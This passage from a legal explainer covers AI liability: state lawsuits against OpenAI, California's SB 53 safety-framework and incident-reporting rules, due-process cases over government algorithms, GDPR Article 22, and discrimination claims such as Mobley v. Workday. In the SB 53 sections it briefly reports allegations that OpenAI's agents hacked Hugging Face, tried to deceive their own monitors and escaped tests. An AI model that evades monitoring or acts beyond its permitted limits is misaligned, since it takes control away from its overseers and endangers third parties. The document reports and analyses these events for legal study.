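On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. They object to specific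 statements, such as the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also object to the general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable".

The specific statements are much better targets for legal claims than the word "trustworthy," which is closer to ordinary advertising. A court can check whether OpenAI kept a pledge about computing power, and a parent may well choose an app by its age rating.

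OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. If so, the timing would weaken the case for a court order but not limit liability for earlier statements.

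The eight states' consumer laws differ on the mental element. Idaho's covers a company that knew, or with due care should have known, that its practice was prohibited. Kansas's main list of deceptive statements applies to those made "knowingly or with reason to know". Arkansas bans knowingly making certain false claims about a product, but also has a broader clause for other deceptive practices. OpenAI could defeat part of the Arkansas case by showing that it honestly believed a claim, but still lose in Idaho over the same claim if a careful company would have checked it. The allegation that whistleblowers warned OpenAI about its products is useful under all three statutes.

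### Laws that require a safety plan

Deception law applies only to what a company chooses to publish. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some publication mandatory. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the largest AI companies reach. Its main duties apply to covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

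Such a developer must write a safety framework, publish it, and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using them internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

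The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a developer fails to publish a framework, does not follow its framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. For the smallest developers that the main duties cover, which have $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The attention that a finding of breach would attract is probably a greater deterrent than the penalty.

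An exception protects a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless statement is not reasonable, so the standard is close to negligence. The exception applies only to statements. Suppose a framework promises a test before every release, and a contractor forges the results of a test it never ran. The company would have a good defence for announcing that the test was done, because it reasonably believed so. It could still face a penalty for releasing the model without the test, since the duty to follow the framework does not depend on the company's state of mind.

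### What California must hear about

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk that has led to harm also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

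The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. It could qualify only under the last category, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test designed to make them hack. Bonta can partly rebut this, because a test of hacking skill is not a test of whether agents will deceive their own monitors, and he alleges that OpenAI's models tried to do so. Even so, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more incidents it later described to his office.

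New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois appears to go further by requiring independent audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. Audits would address a weakness in California's SB 53, which protects employees who report serious dangers but leaves outsiders to discover breaches from what the company publishes or its staff reveal.

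### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated it as its first model to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving, including when OpenAI's staff used it, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

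OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model had both high hacking ability and the ability to work by itself for long periods. It said its indirect tests of the second ability gave no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is about how to interpret OpenAI's safety framework, and what its staff intended when they released the model doesn't matter. SB 53 has no rule for choosing between two readings of a framework. Under the FTC's approach to advertising, a company is responsible for every reasonable meaning of its words, including a false one it did not intend. If a California court treated safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous would hurt its case.

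No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December 2026. Bonta's November suit is the closest thing to enforcement since. Its title page cites the UCL and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, but he may be able to rely on SB 53 indirectly through the UCL's ban on unlawful practices.

### Vague promises, candid warnings and weaker plans

A company can reduce its legal exposure by making vague promises. If a developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a court has little to measure its conduct against, as with a contract that promises "reasonable efforts." SB 53 helps somewhat, because omitting a required topic from a framework is itself a violation. But the statute prescribes the topics and lets the company decide how much detail to give and how strict to be.

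Others worry that the law punishes companies for being honest about risk. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups rely partly on the companies' own acknowledgments of danger, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

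The objection is weakest against a claim for deception, where candour is a defence. If OpenAI had told the public that its agents sometimes escaped from tests, Bonta would have had little to call misleading. The objection is stronger when a company's warnings become evidence that it took an unfair or unreasonable risk, which is how the four groups use them. Compulsory disclosure reduces the problem because a company cannot protect itself by staying silent. Anthropic, for example, had little choice about warning investors, since securities law requires companies selling shares to describe their risks. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a developer can report a failure to the state without giving the report to every potential claimant.

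The most serious worry is that SB 53 could lead to weaker plans, because it makes a strong promise riskier than a weak one. A developer can be penalized for breaking a strict framework but not for following a lax one. It can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change with its reasons within 30 days. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, explaining that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. Neither change is good evidence that fear of liability weakens plans, since OpenAI's came before SB 53 existed and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. But SB 53 permits both changes because it sets no minimum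 level of safety.

The duty to publish reasons makes weakening a plan more embarrassing, and it lets customers, journalists and legislators compare one version with the next. That helps against a company that would otherwise have changed its practice quietly, but it does not stop one that is willing to defend a weaker plan in public. To stop such a company, a legislature would have to specify the safeguards itself or give a regulator the power to reject an inadequate plan.

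### The agency's leaflet

SB 53 does not cover the home-care case. Neither the agency nor its vendor trains models on that scale, and wrongly cutting someone's hours of care is not a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

Deception law fits much better. The leaflet's claim that a nurse reviewed every cut was specific and false, and it would matter to anyone choosing a care provider. If the agency were in California, the attorney general would not need to show that the marketing manager knew the truth, that any client relied on the leaflet, or that it was part of a contract. The maximum penalty would be $25 million if a judge counted one violation for each of the 10,000 clients who received the leaflet, or $1 million if the judge counted only the 400 cuts made without a review.

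The clients would receive none of the penalties. A client suing under the UCL could recover only what she had paid or lost because she believed the leaflet, so most people whose care is free could recover nothing. A court could order the agency to stop deceiving its clients, but the agency might comply by either hiring a nurse or deleting the sentence.

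## Procedures required by law

In a procedural-duty claim, the claimant alleges that the defendant skipped a step the law requires, such as giving notice, explaining a decision, testing a system or having a person review its output. Because a constitution or statute imposes the duty, the defendant cannot remove it by changing its own policies. If a council must give a tenant 28 days' notice before evicting him and gives seven, a court can stop the eviction regardless of whether the clerk disliked the tenant or misread a calendar.

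### Due process in the United States

The oldest duties of this kind apply to governments. The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property "without due process of law", and property includes benefits the person is legally entitled to and jobs they can lose only for good cause. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide what procedure is due by weighing three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce mistakes and how far another safeguard would reduce them, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. A model's error rate bears directly on the second factor, and the test does not consider the motives of the officials who bought the model.

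The claim has one small mental element: the state must take the property deliberately. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had carelessly left on the stairs, and the Court held that carelessness alone is not a deprivation in the constitutional sense. An agency that adopts a system and acts on its results acts deliberately in this sense, even if nobody there suspects that a particular result is wrong.

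### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores from the software company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose it even to the district.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), a suit brought by nine teachers and their union, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores. It also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would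 cost money and might change all the other scores.

The district argued that due process could not force SAS to reveal its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public body cannot explain a score, the remedy is to stop dismissing people because of it. He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of certain groups, such as pupils learning English, at a disadvantage. The teachers did not have to prove this for their procedural claim to survive.

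Smith's ruling allowed the procedural claim to go to trial without finally deciding it. The district then settled, agreeing to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 towards legal costs, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union.

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho used a software tool to set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described the tool's flaws. The state built the tool from only 733 of its 3,512 records because the rest contained errors or gaps. State staff estimated that the tool set the budget too low for 10% to 15% of participants. The state knew it needed to recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little.

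People could appeal, but the state did not tell them why an appeal had failed, and it had no written definition of the "health and safety" standard they had to meet. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody paid an advocate to help them. Winmill held that both the appeal process and the tool's unreliability violated due process. He ordered the state to produce plans to test and improve the tool, define the standard, find each person a representative, and let people use their assessment booklets at hearings.

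Winmill required more than Smith did a year later. Smith asked only whether teachers could check their scores for calculation mistakes, while Winmill also required the tool itself to be reasonably reliable, though he stressed that it need not be perfect. His approach brings a due process claim close to a negligence claim, because a judge has to decide how much testing is enough.

The claimants had already won an order restoring their budgets to pre-July 2011 levels, without proving that any individual budget was wrong. Replacing the tool has taken much longer. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case, the state still had no fair system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

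The Arkansas case depended on a duty owed to the public as a whole. Nurses there decided how many hours of home care a disabled person received until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm instead. Seven recipients alleged that their hours fell by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the state supreme court's 2017 ruling. The consequences they described included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and falling more often, according to another summary, Midpage (2017).

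State law required the department to give public notice before adopting a new rule, and its notice allegedly did not mention the algorithm. The courts blocked the cuts for that reason, without having to decide whether the algorithm was accurate or whether anyone meant to conceal it.

### False fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had obtained benefits by fraud. Fraud requires intent, which the state had to establish. But the agency programmed MiDAS to find fraud if, for example, a claimant did not return a questionnaire, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

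In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested, but the agency took his tax refund the next June. It later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position could claim damages from the state for breaching Michigan's constitution. Such claims are rare because states are broadly immune from being sued for money.

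Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared the state's $20 million settlement. The agency says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who lost money without a chance to defend themselves. "Every settlement class member's claim arises out of this lack of due process," the judge wrote, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

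A separate suit against two of the agency's supervisors failed. US officials are personally liable for damages only if they violated "clearly established" law, meaning that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. The four claimants still in the suit had all received notices and had time to appeal before the state took anything from them, and the federal judges found no earlier case from which the supervisors should have known that this was inadequate. Ignorance of the law can therefore protect an official from damages, but it doesn't prevent a court from ordering the agency to follow the law.

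### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed that she had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. The government asked her to prove otherwise and demanded money if she did not.

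The law let the government recover only debts that existed, and an average does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. Robodebt therefore skipped the step of establishing that the person owed the money. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, which declared it invalid in November 2019 with the government's agreement. The government announced refunds in May 2020.

In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement under which the government paid A$112 million on top of the refunds. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

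| Claim | What the claimants had to prove | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Return of money unlawfully taken (unjust enrichment) | The government received money that it had no legal right to | The government conceded that averaging was not a lawful basis for the debts, and repaid the money |
| Negligence | The government owed recipients a duty of care, broke it and caused loss | Settled in 2021, with real doubt about whether such a duty existed |
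| Knowing abuse of office (misfeasance in public office) | Officials knew they were exceeding their powers, or were recklessly indifferent to that, and to the harm | Settled in 2025, after a public inquiry had found new evidence |

The class action's lawyers had also wanted to show that the government knew the scheme was unlawful, which could have brought extra damages to punish it. Murphy thought the documents he had seen contained little evidence of this, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

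A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later gave reason to doubt him. Its 2023 report, by the former judge Catherine Holmes, showed that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Holmes wrote that elements of misfeasance in public office appeared to exist. The claimants went back to court to reopen the settlement and accuse officials of misfeasance. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and no court ruled on what the officials knew.

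The two claims are unusually easy to compare because they arose from the same conduct against the same people. The claim for the money needed only the statute and the government's own calculations, and it produced refunds less than four years after the scheme expanded nationally. The claim about knowledge needed evidence collected by a Royal Commission, which claimants elsewhere can rarely count on, and it took more than five years longer. It was still worth pursuing, since the 2025 payment was over four times the compensation in the 2021 settlement.

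### Private companies and Article 22 of the GDPR

The due process clause does not bind private companies, so a US business can usually reject a customer by algorithm without explaining why, unless a statute requires an explanation or prohibits the rejection. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

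The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, a company relying on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that a company could use it even if a human could have made the decision.

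In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a lender had refused her. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so on that view she could not have got an explanation from either company. A developer or data supplier can therefore owe the procedural duties even when another company deals with the customer.

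In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Smith did not have this option in the Houston case and could only tell the district to give up the scores or the dismissals.

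The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a regulator can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach, although the company need not have known it was breaking the law. A person claiming compensation does not have to prove the company's fault, because the law presumes it, but she does have to show that the breach harmed her.

### The reviewer who approves everything

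Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which tempts companies to add a person who clicks "approve". Under European regulators' guidance, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found it had not shown that the review was more than largely symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is likewise whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

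Evidence on whether reviewers change outcomes is mixed. Michigan provides one of the few large comparisons. In 2017 the state re-examined old fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
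|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier, widely quoted error rate of 93% came from the first 22,427 cases reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). Findings that had involved an investigator were reversed about half as often, which suggests that the investigators helped, though the agency may have referred the stronger cases to them. Yet 44% of those findings were still wrong. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that in 72% of those reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period and assumed that she was working in weeks when she claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake, and a reviewer who carefully applies such a rule will make it too.

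Other reviewers have rarely intervened. When Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into categories by computer in 2014, staff could override the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Researchers attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of having to justify changes to supervisors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are often unable to make the corrections the policies rely on.

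There is also good evidence that people will overrule a tool. In Pennsylvania's Allegheny County, a technical fault caused a child-protection tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them of the fault. They could compare the score with what the person reporting the concern had told them and with the family's records. Before Idaho abolished reconsideration by a person, 62% of the budgets reconsidered went up. Those were probably the budgets that people had most reason to challenge, so the figure overstates the tool's general error rate, but it shows that the reviewers were willing to change its results.

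Reviewers seem useful when they have information the model lacks, enough time to consider it, and permission to disagree. A claimant who says a review was nominal should therefore look for the override rate, the minutes spent on each file, and what happened to staff who overrode the model, much as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs are doing. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that the review was nominal, because reviewers would also rarely override an accurate model.

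### The right procedure and the wrong result

A defendant can also follow every required step and still make a bad decision. In May 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the algorithm for lack of public notice, and the state adopted an emergency rule to keep using it. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding 5–2. Meanwhile the department invited public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and in October 2018 the judge lifted his ban. The programme had about 8,800 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state could then cut their hours with the same algorithm it had introduced improperly two years earlier.

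The recipients' lawyer wanted the state to go back to nurses' judgment. The federal agency that funds Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, refused to approve a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Officials sometimes have a respectable reason to prefer an algorithm, since two nurses may give the same person different hours of care.

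The Arkansas recipients kept some of their hours while the case continued, and the state had to defend its method in public. In January 2019 the state switched to a different method, but about 30 people soon told their lawyers that it had removed them from the programme. Procedure makes some errors easier to find and correct, but it does not give anyone a right to a correct decision. A claimant who wants that right has to rely on a rule about the result, such as the statute that defines who qualifies for care, or bring a claim that the decision was careless.

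Procedures also depend on people using them. In Michigan, people appealed only 4,955 fraud findings from the MiDAS period and left 62,784 unappealed. Many of those who did not appeal had never seen the accusation. A right to challenge a decision therefore protects far fewer people than a duty to check the decision before acting on it.

### Rules that only a regulator can enforce

A procedural duty is of limited use to the person harmed if she cannot sue over it. This is a weakness of the EU's AI Act, which imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use for hiring, lenders use to assess credit and public bodies use to grant or reduce benefits. Their deployers must give trained people the authority to oversee the system, follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that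 it is being used on them. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them:

| Duties on deployers | Start date |
|---|---|
| Not using banned systems, such as those that infer employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

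National authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. A person affected by a high-risk decision will be able to demand an explanation and complain to the authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI harms but dropped it in 2025. Until December 2027, someone rejected by a hiring model will depend mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

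Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Using an unaudited tool breaks the law even if the tool is fair, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply while publishing very poor results. Enforcement has been weak.

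In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Employers also had a reason not to publish audits, since one that shows unequal results could help someone suing for discrimination.

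The city's consumer protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Candidates who are never told about a tool are unlikely to complain, so this approach works worst against the employers that ignore the law most completely. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

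Unlike private claimants, regulators can inspect a company before anybody is hurt, and they do not have to prove that a missing audit caused a particular loss. A private right also does not guarantee a remedy. In *Filyaw v. Corsi*, a Nebraska woman claimed that the state had ended her Medicaid coverage without proper notice. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit held that the state's immunity barred her suit, although most federal appeals courts that have considered the question would have let such a case proceed.

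### Skipped steps in the home-care case

Suppose the home-care agency runs a state's Medicaid programme, so due process applies, and it sent clients their new schedules without giving reasons or a chance to object. A court could restore all 400 clients' hours at the agency's expense until it gave proper notice, as the Idaho court restored budgets. This would include the 160 clients whose cuts were correct, because nobody can tell which cuts were correct until the agency follows the procedure.

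Damages are more limited. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without proper hearings could recover no more than one dollar if the suspensions were justified. The same rule would leave the 160 clients with a token sum. The 240 wrongly cut clients could seek the value of their lost hours if a fair procedure would have saved them. That may include the 30 clients in whose cases a nurse would have missed the error, because a client can bring her doctor or daughter to a hearing to describe what she cannot do alone.

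If the agency is a private business, a US client has no due process claim unless it is acting for the state. An EU client has a claim under Article 22 because no nurse reviewed any cut, which made the decisions solely automated. She can insist that a person reconsider her cut. If she seeks compensation, the agency must prove that it was not at fault, and its belief that the model was accurate would not explain why it had no reviewer. The *SCHUFA* ruling would extend to the vendor only if the vendor calculated the hours. If the vendor merely sold the agency the software, only the agency must provide a human reviewer.

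## Discrimination shown by results, not motive

A company can follow every required procedure and still use a model that harms one group far more than another. US discrimination law offers two claims over that harm. Disparate treatment, or deliberate discrimination, requires proof of motive. Disparate impact requires only proof that a neutral-looking practice had unequal results. A claimant who relies on disparate impact doesn't have to prove motive, the hardest part of a disparate treatment claim, but she must prove the disparity with statistics and can usually recover less money.

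### Disparate treatment

Employers rarely admit to a discriminatory motive, so courts let claimants prove it indirectly. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected while the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her. Finally, she must prove that this reason was a pretext for discrimination.

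A hiring model makes the last step very difficult, because an employer that says it rejected her for a low model score is probably telling the truth. She could still win by showing that a manager chose the model to keep people like her out, or that somebody wrote the exclusion into the software, as in the iTutorGroup case. But if the employer honestly relied on a biased model, she has no hidden motive to find.

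### Disparate impact

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina electricity company required a high school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men, and neither requirement had much to do with the work. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court ruled for the black workers anyway, because the law covered the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

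In 1991 Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would restrict such claims, sets out the three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
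3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a retailer's model marks down applicants with gaps in their work history and rejects more women than men as a result. The retailer would have to show that the score relates to performance in the job. A rejected woman could reply that the model predicts performance just as well without the data on gaps, though she would probably need an expert and access to the retailer's data to prove it. Developers can often train several models of similar accuracy that affect groups differently, so a good alternative may be easier to find for software than for a diploma requirement.

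Title VII also helps claimants challenge opaque models. If a claimant shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. She then does not have to identify which input caused the gap in outcomes.

| | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact under Title VII | Disparate impact on older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant proves | Motive | Unequal results caused by a practice | Unequal results caused by a practice |
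| Employer's answer | A lawful reason | The practice is job related and necessary | It relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Claimant's reply | The reason is a pretext | An equally good practice has less impact | None |
| Money | Lost pay, and damages for distress or as punishment | Lost pay | Lost pay |

### Measuring unequal results

The best-known measure of impact comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies. Under their four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The bias audits that New York City requires report the same kind of ratio.

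Suppose the home-care agency sorts its clients by age:

| | Clients over 80 | Younger clients | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 4,000 | 6,000 | |
| Lost hours | 280 (7%) | 120 (2%) | 3.5 times the rate |
| Kept their hours | 3,720 (93%) | 5,880 (98%) | Ratio of 0.95 |

The agency comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, although its older clients were 3.5 times as likely as younger ones to lose hours. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If age made no difference, about 4% of each group would have lost hours, and the standard error, the typical size of a random gap between the groups, would be √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/4,000 + 1/6,000)), or 0.4 percentage points. The actual gap is 5 points, or 12.5 standard errors. The Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious.

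The four-fifths rule works reasonably well for hiring, where many applicants in every group are rejected. When the harm is rare, nearly everyone in both groups avoids it, so the ratio between the shares who avoid it stays close to 1. If 2% of younger clients received cuts, the share of clients over 80 receiving them could reach 21.6%, nearly 11 times as high, before the ratio fell to 0.8.

Comparing the rates of harm reveals the gap, but it can make a trivial gap look serious, since rates of 2 and 7 in 10,000 also differ by a factor of 3.5. The standard-error test shows only whether chance could explain the gap, and its result depends on the number of people. If the agency had only 100 clients, its rates would differ by just 1.25 standard errors. The number of people affected is probably the most useful figure for a judge. If clients over 80 had lost hours at the younger clients' rate, 80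 of them would have been affected instead of 280.

A federal appeals court faced a similar choice in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about a hair test for drugs. More than 98% of black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, so the test met the four-fifths rule. The judges still found enough evidence of impact because the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

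### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading AI case concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

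In July 2024 Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in the new version of the complaint because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims proceed on the same facts. Mobley had been repeatedly rejected for jobs he appeared qualified for, sometimes at hours when no recruiter was likely to be working, which was enough to suggest that an automated practice was responsible.

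Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, which could have ended the case. Lin rejected his theory that it was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it recruited workers for its customers. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A spreadsheet that applies an employer's own filter would not make its maker an agent. Software cannot be a legal agent, but under this theory the agent is Workday itself.

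On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Lin treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy affecting all of them. Each person must choose to join an age case, and more than 15,000 have done so.

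On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring impact claims under federal age law. Two federal appeals courts had decided the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so a higher court may yet overturn her ruling. She also dismissed one applicant's disability claim because the applicant had not explained how the tools disadvantaged disabled people. The plaintiffs responded that the tools use information such as career breaks, which often accompany serious illness.

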